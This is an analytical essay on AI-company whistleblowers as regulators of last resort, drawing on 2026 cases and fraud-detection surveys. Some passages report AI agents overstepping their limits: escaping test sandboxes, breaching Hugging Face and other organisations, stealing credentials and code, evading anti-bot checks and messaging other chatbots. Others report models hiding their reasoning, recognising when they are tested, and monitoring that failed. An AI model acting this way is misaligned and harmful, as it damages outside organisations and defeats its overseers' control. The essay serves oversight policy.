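# AI whistleblowers as regulators of last resort: the case for and against relying on insiders

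## Why are AI whistleblowers called regulators of last resort?

AI whistleblowers are current or former insiders of AI companies who report wrongdoing or danger to someone who might act on it. The best known have worked at frontier developers such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models. Their reports matter because the companies know a great deal about their own systems that the officials who oversee them do not.

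Apoorv Agarwal, a doctoral researcher at Coventry University in England, called AI whistleblowers "regulators of last resort" in the university's *AI Whistleblowers* (February 2026), an essay also credited to Dimitrios Kafteranis and Adam Fenton. He argues that regulators cannot see inside AI companies, that insiders can give warnings before a product is released, and that there is almost no official oversight.

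Agarwal blames regulators' lack of information on trade-secret claims and non-disclosure agreements, the contracts that forbid staff to share a company's confidential information. His example is a leaked Meta document, reported by Reuters, that allowed the company's chatbot to hold "romantic" chats with children. Other newspapers had already described such chats, but readers could have put them down to a glitch. The document showed that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rule, which outsiders could not have learned by testing the chatbot.

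Other work supports him. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, cite a 2024 index of how open 14 large developers were. On average, the developers scored 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about the effects of their models once in use. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, add that government agencies employ few people with the technical training to close this gap. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for whistleblower protections, says in its *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) that employees detect risks far better than "hypothetical regulators" would.

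The timing argument is that outside authorities react after the damage, whereas an engineer or company lawyer can spot a flaw during development or testing. The Meta case does not support this, because the chatbot was already in public use when the document leaked. A better example came in November 2026, when more than two dozen sources described problems with unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, including some that hid how they reached their answers, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, which relays reporting by Axios. So insiders can warn early, but it is harder to tell whether these warnings were accurate, since they reached the public second-hand and from unnamed sources.

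Agarwal overstates the lack of official supervision of AI when he calls it "zero oversight". He himself cites the European Union's AI Act, and the podcast host Rob Wiblin notes that California, Illinois and New York have also passed AI safety laws (Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*). But Agarwal's contrast between AI and products such as aircraft and medicines, whose makers must show compliance before selling them, still holds.

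His proposals address the risks that insiders face. He wants them to have a safe reporting channel, protection from retaliation and long court battles, and financial rewards large enough to offset a damaged career. He also wants to stop companies from using trade secrets and non-disclosure agreements to block reports. He cites the EU's anonymous tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act as a model, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how well it works.

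### Who counts as a whistleblower

Wilson and colleagues sort reports into three types by recipient. An internal report goes to a manager, hotline or board within the company. An external report goes to a government body with some authority over the matter. A public disclosure goes to the press, campaigners or the public. The choice has legal consequences. For example, under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, an insider who needs a trade secret to support a claim may show it to a lawyer or an official, but not to a newspaper.

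Whistleblower laws usually require only reasonable belief, meaning that the person had good grounds for the report even if it later proves mistaken. Statutes differ more over what someone may report. California's general whistleblower law covers violations of a law or regulation, and *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the Institute for Law & AI, identifies the main gap as serious dangers that break no law. That gap is wide in AI. For example, Bommasani and colleagues describe a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may be dangerous but legal. A definition limited to law-breaking would leave out much of what AI insiders say they fear, so the broader definition, which covers wrongdoing or danger, suits the subject better.

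Taking or using a company's secrets does not make someone a whistleblower. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken thousands of pages on Google's AI technology to benefit China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. WIRED reported, in a story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, that OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information in connection with bets on prediction markets. On these accounts, neither person was trying to warn anyone.

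Resigning with a public warning is closer to whistleblowing. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and said that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives", according to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Such a statement gives the speaker's judgement of where an industry is heading. It becomes whistleblowing when the speaker adds facts about a particular act or danger that the listener did not have. Commentators often ignore the difference. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned with an essay about the need for a better safety culture. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the blogger thezvi, described this as blowing the whistle.

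Some cases are hard to classify because the two sides dispute the facts. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" over sensitive information, while the three said it had put corporate interests before safety. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the stated reason for his firing was the way he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate an attack by its AI agents on the developer platform Hugging Face. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said it looked as if the company was firing whistleblowers, as reported in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

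It is unclear whether Korbak was a whistleblower. METR, an evaluator that the company invited in, is neither a manager nor an official, and is hardly the public. Wilson and colleagues would still class a disclosure to METR under the public route, because they include every recipient outside the company and the government in that route. But Korbak also said that talking to METR was his job, and if so, he may not have been whistleblowing.

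### The "Right to Warn" letter

Signing an open letter is different again. The demand for AI whistleblower protection took shape in the most important example, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published it on 4 June 2024, weeks after a public row over OpenAI exit agreements that tied departing staff's shares to their silence. The signatories asked for conditions under which they could make disclosures, but they revealed no particular incident or secret in the letter.

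Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Six signed anonymously, four of whom worked at OpenAI at the time. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who signed by name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, all eminent AI researchers, endorsed the text.

Their reasoning ran as follows. AI companies hold information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. They have weak duties to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. Employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements leave them free to complain only to the company that may be at fault, and ordinary whistleblower law concentrates on illegal acts when many of the feared risks are unregulated. The signatories therefore asked companies to commit to four principles:

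1. No agreement may bar criticism over risk, and no company may punish such criticism by blocking a person's vested shares or other vested benefits.
2. Staff and former staff get a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. The company supports open criticism, including in public, so long as the critics protect trade secrets.
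4. The company does not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

William Saunders, one of the signatories, later explained that each request concerns a different kind of information (Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*). The first covers opinions and facts already public. The second covers confidential information that bears on a concern, and the third covers the same information minus intellectual property. Only the fourth covers everything, and it is conditional. Saunders approves of a hypothetical employee, Eve, who uses her company's anonymous channel, hears nothing within the 30 days that company policy allows for an answer, and then talks to a reporter while revealing as little as she can. He would not approve if she skipped the channel and posted a rant containing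 intellectual property.

The letter's signatories did not trust corporate governance to restrain AI companies, yet they asked those same companies for promises. Two later resolutions, described in Tech Policy Press' *Stopping AI Harm Starts With Protecting Whistleblowers*, had the same weakness because they only urged companies to make voluntary commitments. Wilson and colleagues instead asked Congress for a statute in 2025, and Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) were still asking for legislation more than a year later in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

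### What an insider can and cannot do

A regulator has four tasks: finding a problem, judging how serious it is, ordering a remedy, and enforcing the order. How much of this work could insiders do if they had every protection on that list?

These tasks can fall to different people, as they do in American aviation. In the system Wilson and colleagues describe, an airline or aircraft worker reports a hazard to the employer or the federal government, and the Federal Aviation Administration investigates, enforces the rules and issues sanctions. The one power workers have themselves is to refuse work that they reasonably believe violates aviation rules, but a refusal withdraws only one person's labour and does not ground the fleet.

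An AI insider can do the first task, and may be better placed for it than anyone else. They can help with the second by explaining what a test measured or which results a company left out of a published summary, but they can't do it alone. One employee sees only part of a large organisation and may have a quarrel with it, so somebody else has to weigh the claim against other evidence. Where no competent regulator exists, Saunders wanted an independent organisation to assess concerns. It would have no incentive to play them down and a duty to keep confidential material safe.

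Insiders have no authority to carry out the last two tasks. A researcher cannot order an employer to stop training a model, or fine it for continuing. Those powers belong to officials and courts, if they exist at all, and they may be narrow. Wiblin describes a draft federal bill, which Anthropic had circulated privately, that would let the government halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary took a detailed case to a single court in Washington. Any order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. An insider's testimony might help the government's case, but an insider could not bring one.

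Insiders do have leverage. Wiblin argues that AI companies fear their own staff will decide they are working for "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need. This pressure can change a company's conduct quickly, but the company still decides whether to give way. IBTimes UK reported that after the warnings of November 2026, politicians called for oversight, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. None of these responses was an order that the companies had to follow. Bommasani and colleagues argue more generally that if AI causes harm, disclosure alone will not put it right.

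"Regulator" is therefore a generous word for someone who does one of the four tasks and part of another. "Witness" would be closer.

### Backstop or substitute

"Last resort" is also ambiguous, and this ambiguity matters more. It can mean that insiders are a backstop, speaking up when other checks fail. Similarly, Bommasani and colleagues expect most information to come from deliberate disclosure by developers, with employees stepping in "under exceptional circumstances". *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign post from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, uses the "Swiss cheese" model of risk management, in which every layer of protection has holes, so safety depends on having several layers.

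Or it can mean that insiders are a substitute for checks that nobody has built. The "Right to Warn" signatories argued from this position when they wrote that employees are among the few who can hold companies to account "so long as there is no effective government oversight". Shaunna Thomas, who runs a political action committee on AI, told Common Dreams much the same: without clear regulations, insiders are "a crucial factor" in public safety. Wiblin adds a reason of speed, that there often will not be time to wait for legislation. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, complain that under the voluntary accord which leading AI companies signed in September 2026, each company shares only what it wants. (Koch works to support AI whistleblowers and also co-wrote the two appeals to Congress. A good deal of the written case for relying on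 insiders comes from a small circle of people who assist them.)

The objections to relying on whistleblowers as a last resort are practical. Whistleblowers may not expose what other safeguards miss, because a company that wants to mislead its auditors can confine the truth to a few trusted employees, none of whom may talk. Protecting disclosure can also lead to false alarms and leaked secrets, and the benefits may not justify these harms if audits and inspections already catch most problems. Evidence can settle much of this, and better laws can make whistleblowing more likely to work.

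A more basic problem with relying on whistleblowers in place of a regulator is that nobody would have a duty to act on their reports, even if they reported promptly, accurately and without fear. There would still be no one to issue orders and enforce them. Nobody chose these employees to decide which risks the public should hear about, and they may lose their careers for doing a public job. Stronger whistleblower protection reduces the risk to their careers but doesn't solve the other problems. Defenders can reply that they never meant the arrangement to be permanent, and that public pressure is better than silence while legislatures catch up. That is a fair defence of whistleblowing in an emergency, but it doesn't give governments a reason to delay creating an authority that can act on what insiders report.

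Agarwal switches between the two meanings. His phrase "zero oversight" describes a world in which insiders must stand in for regulators, but he also says that employees should bring problems to regulators "for corrective action", which assumes that regulators exist and can correct them. His European model assumes the same. The claim is strongest in this second sense, where an insider finds the problem and an authority can correct it.

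## What have AI insiders revealed that regulators could not see?

*Silicon Sentinels* (2025), a law review article by Jason Green-Lowe, Fynn Fehrenbach and Mark Reddish of the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, argues that AI insiders should be able to reveal what others have missed. Its argument rests on the gap in knowledge between AI companies and governments, known as information asymmetry. *INSIDE AI #16* (2025), a newsletter from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), summarises three causes. First, developers update their models so quickly that any analysis of a trend is obsolete by the time someone finishes it. Second, the inner workings of large language models are hard to interpret, so their behaviour is hard to predict. Third, governments are short of AI experts, and Silicon Valley and Washington differ so much in culture that they communicate badly and don't trust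 each other.

The speed of development gives insiders an advantage because they work with a model before anyone else has it. But if nobody understands why a model behaves as it does, its developer's employees have no explanation to leak. Agarwal misses this in the Coventry University essay when he writes that whistleblowers can "help decrypt the black-box nature of AI". The Meta leak he cites revealed a decision by the company's staff but nothing about how the model works. The shortage of experts makes officials more dependent on insiders but also less able to judge whether an insider is right.

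Green-Lowe and his co-authors want the law to protect people ranging from full-time engineers to outside auditors who disclose a possible "critical harm", such as mass casualties or large-scale economic damage. The protection would apply even if the company had broken no law, and whistleblowers could seek redress for retaliation both in court and through an administrative agency.

Legal scholars make a similar case about companies in general. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes whistleblowing as particularly effective where one side holds most of the information, as in corporate wrongdoing. *The Promise and Perils of Tech Whistleblowing* (Bloch-Wehba, 2024) finds such information gaps throughout the technology industry and credits insiders with prompting congressional hearings, bills and critical press coverage. A hearing shows that a disclosure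 had influence, but officials might have been able to find the same facts another way. The argument therefore needs testing against what AI insiders have disclosed.

### What staff can see, from training to release

Companies owe governments some information. SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, requires frontier developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents, according to AIWI's description of the bill that summer. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, and one purpose of that rule is to narrow the information gap, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. Before California acted, most American arrangements for telling the government about AI risks were voluntary (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*).

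These duties leave a lot out. A safety protocol describes what a company intends to do, but outsiders cannot tell from it whether staff follow it. A company files an incident report only after something has gone wrong and it has decided that the event counts. The scope of the European duty is also uncertain. LawAI argues that it should cover cybersecurity breaches, and the European Commission agrees, but the Commission's view is not binding, and the Act's wording fits finished AI systems better than the models underneath them.

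The staff who train a model know what data goes into it, what shortcuts the team takes and how much of the result is the company's own work. Companies can usually treat such details as trade secrets. A 2025 dispute over Huawei, which AIWI describes, shows how much outsiders can still find out. The research group HonestAGI compared the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) of Huawei's new Pangu Pro MoE model with those of a model from Alibaba, another Chinese company. It found a correlation of 0.927, whereas comparisons of similar models usually do not exceed 0.7. This suggested that Huawei had not trained its model independently.

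An anonymous writer who claimed to work for Huawei alleged that one of its teams had repeatedly taken competitors' trained models to show rapid progress without training its own. Huawei acknowledged only that it had referred to open-source work, which it called common practice. HonestAGI could measure the resemblance because Huawei had published the model, but a correlation can't show intent. If Huawei had kept the model private, only its own staff could have raised concerns.

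During testing, staff also know which safeguards the company has switched off and whether anyone is watching. OpenAI's 2026 tests of hacking ability are a well-documented example. The company gave broad hacking assignments to its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. It disabled the safeguards of its commercial products and relied on a sandbox, an isolated software environment, to contain the agents. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents had reached the open internet by 26 May, and that an internal team noticed. OpenAI published its fullest account three months later. A company could easily decide that an escape that has not yet hurt anyone falls below the threshold for an incident report.

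Companies also use new models internally before releasing them. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* argues that catastrophic risks could emerge at this stage, and that whistleblowing is probably the only way for regulators, or even other staff, to learn whether a company applies its voluntary safety standards. The Hugging Face breach gives some support to the concern about unreleased models, although it happened in a test rather than in everyday internal use. An unreleased OpenAI model carried out most of the breach. OpenAI had trained it to be more persistent than many other models and to cooperate more with other agents. Checks on released products would have missed this model, so governments depend heavily on what developers tell them about models at this stage.

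After release, anyone can test a model, and outsiders may find faults that the developer overlooked. Staff then have less of an advantage in knowing what the model does, but they still know which faults the company had already found and who decided to accept them.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the press reported that OpenAI was pushing departing employees to sign very broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements. A non-disparagement agreement forbids someone to criticise a company, even with public facts. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold point out that the terms would have indefinitely barred former staff from criticising OpenAI. OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the terms, which confirmed that they existed.

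Testing a model could not have uncovered these contracts. They helped explain why people who knew about the dangers of AI said so little, though the contracts themselves contained no information about those dangers. A regulator unaware of the contracts could have taken the small number of complaints from OpenAI's former staff as a sign that they had few concerns.

In July 2024 it emerged that insiders had also complained about the contracts to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. They said OpenAI's agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI conceded the terms that became public in May, but Transformer reports that it disputed this more serious allegation and said it had never tried to bar such disclosures.

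Five US senators then wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In October 2024 OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, though Transformer found few specific protections in it and noted that reports go through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company. AIWI says the case influenced three pieces of legislation: SB 53, a bill in Michigan and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley. In a wider review of named technology whistleblowers, AIWI credits only two with significant influence on new laws: Daniel Kokotajlo, for his part in the "Right to Warn" letter, and Frances Haugen, who leaked documents from Facebook. AIWI campaigns for such laws and has reason to credit whistleblowers with them, but its judgement is more credible because it credits only two.

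AIWI notes that nobody has publicly disclosed whether the complaint led the Commission to take any direct action. Of the four cases in this section, only this one clearly involved an external report, so it is the best test of whether a government will act formally on what AI insiders tell it. None of the four is therefore a confirmed example of an agency doing so.

### Meta's chatbot rules

In 2025, Reuters reported on the leaked Meta document, titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Besides "romantic" chats with children, the rules allowed the chatbot to generate false medical information and hate speech, according to the Coventry University essay. Reuters reported that Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages about romantic talk with children after the news agency asked about them.

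Outsiders had already noticed the chats, but the leak showed that they were company policy, not a glitch. This matters to a regulator because a company that caused a problem by choice rather than by mistake may deserve a penalty as well as having to fix it. The leak was also unusually strong evidence, since a written rule with a record of approvals is harder to dispute than an employee's memory of a meeting.

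Yet the complexity of AI played no part in keeping this secret. Anyone who could read English could understand the document, and an authority with the power to demand internal records could have obtained it without a leaker, if it had known to ask. This weakens one part of the argument in *Silicon Sentinels*. Regulators cannot see some things because AI is fast-moving and opaque, and others because legislators have not given anyone the power to look. Insiders are hard to replace only in the first case. In the second, their main contribution may be to tell an investigator which document to request.

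### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives with concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security protocols. The New York Times, which saw the messages, published the story in late September, more than two months after the breach. DT Next carried the report under the title *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

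Two employees also told the newspaper that staff had raised such concerns for months, including about weaknesses in the software that OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. They said the company brushed them aside or acted too slowly each time. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, did not deny the exchange in his quoted remarks. He said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for them, and he recognised "a need to move faster".

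OpenAI's own report on the breach, published in August, also supports the employees. In it, OpenAI admitted that its models had lacked systems to review and block risky activity automatically, and that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as Metz and Stone report. According to Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, the same report shows that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. During the attack, the agents obtained Hugging Face credentials, moved through protected systems and downloaded source code.

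It is harder to say whether listening to the two employees would have prevented the breach. In October, OpenAI said it had replayed the episode with new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). This suggests better monitoring would have helped. But OpenAI ran the replay itself, and catching an attack that engineers have already studied is easier than catching a new one.

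The timing shows both the promise and the limits of relying on insiders. The agents did much of their work inside Hugging Face within 13 hours. No whistleblowing procedure could have stopped them in that time. The company policy in Saunders's hypothetical example allowed 30 days just for an answer. But more than a month passed between the agents' first access to the internet in late May and the breach, and the emails to executives were earlier still. An authority that had learned of the weak monitoring then would have had time to ask questions. The employees reported it internally, however, so the information stayed with the people who had already decided that speed came first.

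Congress had trouble getting this information even after the breach. Greg Casar, the Democratic congressman, had asked OpenAI about its security, and the company answered on 31 August without mentioning the employees' warnings. Constantin reports that Casar and 19 other House Democrats complained about the omission in a letter of 29 October and asked 11 further sets of questions. Of the four cases, this one best supports the argument from information asymmetry, because legislators had asked the company directly and still learned of the warnings to executives only through the press, which had heard about them from insiders.

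Internal reports can work, however. On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its own researchers had raised, according to DT Next. By then Congress, the press and the public were putting pressure on the company, which may explain why it took its researchers more seriously than it had in the spring.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

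Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention but revealed far fewer new facts. His announcement on X received more than 125 million views. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first large stage of training a model. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) wrongly placed all three years at Anthropic. He had been there for four months and left before any of his shares vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

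He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His claim that came closest to a disclosure, reported in The Indian Express' *‘Gambling with our lives’*, was that executives and senior researchers who speak carefully to the press express fear in private. Comparing his two employers, he said that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it and carried on because they believed someone less careful would otherwise get there first.

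Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what their developers intend (alignment science), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). His reply confirms that at least one senior researcher holds the belief Coxon described, but not that the belief is true.

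Coxon gave no details of an unsafe model, a hidden test result or a broken rule. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. According to Mint, he worried that the pressure to win would eventually lead companies to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. A regulator who read every post would have learned a lot about the mood inside two companies, but not what to inspect.

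Politicians still responded, and more broadly than they had to earlier warnings from AI company staff, according to *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, a Reuters report carried by The Korea Times. Democrats led the calls for new rules, but some Republicans joined them, including Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee that oversees the Commerce Department. In the same week, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI questions about the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI backed mandatory national safety requirements, and California enacted a law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products.

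Coxon deserves credit for only some of this. The Senate's Republican leader had been working on an AI bill before the resignation, and six House members from both parties had proposed mandatory security audits in July. Hawley was asking about a breach that Coxon had not revealed. Coxon's posts seem to have increased the pressure for measures that others had already prepared.

The two OpenAI employees described a specific weakness that the company could have fixed, but nobody with power over OpenAI heard about it in time. Coxon gave a general warning to a vast audience, and senators responded within days. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that political attention follows the size of an insider's audience more closely than the quality of the information, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes insiders will supply regulators with facts.

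Many AI insiders attract less notice than Coxon because they don't give their names. AIWI (2026) identified sixteen further cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which people raised safety concerns anonymously through journalists. It found their concerns, if anything, more specific about company operations than those of six better-known whistleblowers who eventually identified themselves. One case concerned a request from the Pentagon to Anthropic. These insiders may be giving the public the kind of detail Coxon left out, but officials then receive it through a newspaper and can't easily question the insider.

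### Who exposed the incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face breach was one of several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents entered, or tried to enter, other organisations' systems. DT Next reported that OpenAI's agents caused about a dozen of them, including cases where they tried to message other chatbots or moved files onto the open internet without permission. If insiders are the only people who can see what goes wrong inside AI companies, they should have been the first to expose many of these incidents.

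The evidence on who made these disclosures is scattered. Turner, Scorah and Koch list the main OpenAI cases in their essay on the White House accord. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had itself disclosed that its agents probed US government websites. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic had announced the breaches itself.

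| Incident | Whose agents | Who exposed it first | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | The victim; OpenAI disclosed its role afterwards | Koch |
| Hijacking of a German-language wiki | OpenAI | Outside investigators, after OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks | Koch |
| Incident involving an Australian Medicare website | OpenAI | Unclear; The New York Times covered it on 23 September | Koch |
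| Probing of US government websites | OpenAI | The company | Associated Press |
| Breaches of three organisations during tests | Anthropic | The company | Anadolu Agency |
| Attacks on outside systems by agents that escaped tests | Google and Meta | The companies | DT Next |

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also announced a serious failure to contain its agents that summer, according to LawAI (2026). A public authority can evidently lose control of agents much as a company can.

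None of these incidents is known to have first come to light through an insider, which is a serious problem for the strong form of the claim. An agent that breaks into another organisation leaves traces on that organisation's machines, and the owners can find them without help from the developer's staff. Investigators can also work backwards from public evidence. In September a group of engineers and researchers reported that agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to message Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and had used other AI models to get past a website's anti-bot checks. Two of the clearest examples of exposure by outsiders come from Turner and his co-authors, who themselves help whistleblowers.

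Outsiders have also found weaknesses at OpenAI. In July researchers at Hacktron, a security company, told OpenAI that they had used an Anthropic model to find a way into its systems. They could have read employees' messages on Slack, the workplace messaging platform. OpenAI's chief information security officer called it "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and the company paid them $6,500, as DT Next reports. Like the two employees who warned about monitoring, the researchers had found a real weakness, and OpenAI first responded to both groups with irritation or delay. Such warnings do little good if only the company receives them and it is free to ignore them.

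The table is biased against insiders because it can include only incidents that somebody exposed, and outsiders can detect intrusions into other people's systems. If a company altered a test result or dropped a safeguard without telling anyone, no victim would find traces of it. The word "first" also leaves out some of what insiders do, because when a company announces an incident, an employee may have found it and pressed managers to publish without anyone outside knowing. The count therefore can't be used to estimate how much insiders know in general.

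The Hugging Face case shows which insider knowledge is hard to obtain elsewhere. Hugging Face could discover the break-in, but it could not know that OpenAI's agents had been escaping their test environment since May, or that employees had warned about weak monitoring. Companies may not volunteer such facts. Turner, Scorah and Koch cite a complaint that OpenAI was "refusing to tell" members of Congress about other incidents. So although outsiders can often detect the damage, insiders know what warnings came before it and what managers did with them. The case supports this claim well, though the claim is narrower than Agarwal's.

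### What insiders cannot see

Even this narrower claim assumes that the person who wants to speak has seen the evidence, but in a large company that person may work in a different team. In the Huawei account, for example, the writer alleged that colleagues had tried to remove traces of Alibaba's model, partly by training on poor-quality data, but had only heard this from others. If the allegation is true, the people with direct knowledge were the ones who had done it, and they had the most to lose.

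Companies differ in how much their teams can see of each other's work. Calvin French-Owen, who left OpenAI in 2025, described a workplace where almost everything ran on Slack and researchers could start projects without much permission. Even there, according to AIWI, he recalled that teams had built three or four separate prototypes of Codex, the company's coding tool, before its launch. A company that fears leaks has a motive to close off more of its work, and OpenAI may have had that motive in October 2026, when it dismissed three researchers over sensitive information. If governments came to rely on whistleblowers, dishonest companies would have another reason to divide work so that few employees understood the whole.

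Researchers on international AI agreements have studied how one country could check that another was keeping its promises, and they included whistleblower programmes among the possible methods. A country with something to hide could conceal violations from most of its staff, intimidate potential whistleblowers, choose loyal people for the work, or control what information staff received. According to AIWI's summary, the study concludes that these weaknesses limit the usefulness of such programmes in sensitive areas like national security. A company has fewer ways to intimidate people than a state does, but it can divide up the work just as easily.

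The other limit is that insiders cannot reveal what nobody has noticed, and this becomes a bigger problem as AI systems do more of the research themselves. An agent can write code, run an experiment and act on the result without any employee following each step. People missed some of the incidents of 2026 as they happened. A later review at OpenAI found cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed at the time, and agents from Google, Meta and Anthropic attacked outside systems without their developers' knowledge, according to DT Next.

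Staff may find such reviews harder in future. Turner, Scorah and Koch say that OpenAI did not monitor the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, even after catching them breaking out of confinement to work together. They add that OpenAI's technical paper describes its later model GPT-6 Astra as harder to monitor. According to Mint, Coxon told Axios that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. If so, a researcher who watches a test may still not see how the model behaves elsewhere. When agents have worked unobserved, the best evidence is the log of their actions, and an employee has an advantage over an outside investigator only while the company keeps that log private.

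## How much wrongdoing do whistleblowers expose in other industries?

Campaigners for AI whistleblower laws point to industries that have relied on insiders for longer. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative's guide for legislators, calls whistleblower protections "extremely effective" because they surface 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. The survey behind these figures doesn't support the conclusion that employees find more than twice as much fraud as internal auditors, but other research gives better reasons to think that whistleblowing works.

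### Where the 40% figure comes from

Ganz and Koch took the figure from a law review article by Sonia Katyal, *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Katyal wrote that nearly 40% of initial fraud detections came from employee tips, compared with 16.5% from internal audits and 13.4% from management reviews. She cites a San Francisco Chronicle article of February 2017, but the numbers almost certainly originated in the *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* (2016), because all three match. That report is a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators.

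ACFE found that tips uncovered 39.1% of the frauds in its survey. Employees supplied 51.5% of those tips, and much of the rest came from customers, suppliers and anonymous sources. Employee tips therefore uncovered about 20% of the frauds, or at most 26% if every anonymous tip also came from an employee. Katyal's article, however, credits employees with all of the tips. Ganz and Koch change the claim again by crediting whistleblower protections. The survey recorded how each fraud came to light, but not whether any law protected the person who spoke up.

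With the correct figure, employees were only a few percentage points ahead of internal auditors in 2016, and their lead has since grown a little. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the latest edition, tips uncovered 43% of frauds and employees supplied 55% of the tips. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) and the 2006 survey, which the Journal of Accountancy summarised, help to show the trend.

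| Edition | Frauds uncovered by tips | Share of tips from employees | Frauds uncovered by employee tips (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 34% | nearly two-thirds | about 22% |
| 2016 | 39% | 52% | about 20% |
| 2024 | 43% | 52% | about 22% |
| 2026 | 43% | 55% | about 24% |

The 2006 figures are not strictly comparable, because some companies in that survey named more than one method of detection. Still, employees seem to have uncovered between a fifth and a quarter of these frauds for two decades. In 2026 their share was well above the 15% uncovered by internal audit. External auditors uncovered only 3.8% of the frauds in 2016, though ACFE points out that an ordinary external audit isn't mainly designed to look for fraud.

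### What the fraud survey measures

ACFE collected its cases through an online survey open to its certified examiners, so they are not a random sample of frauds. The survey ran between July and September 2025 and asked each respondent to describe the largest case they had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them.

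The survey includes only frauds that someone discovered, so the 43% is a share of detected frauds and does not show what share of all fraud comes to light through tips. Most respondents (59%) worked as in-house examiners for a single organisation, so companies that employ such people are probably over-represented. The share also varies by region. Tips uncovered 52% of the frauds in the Asia-Pacific region but only 36% in the United States and Canada, where most of the AI companies in the whistleblowing debate are based.

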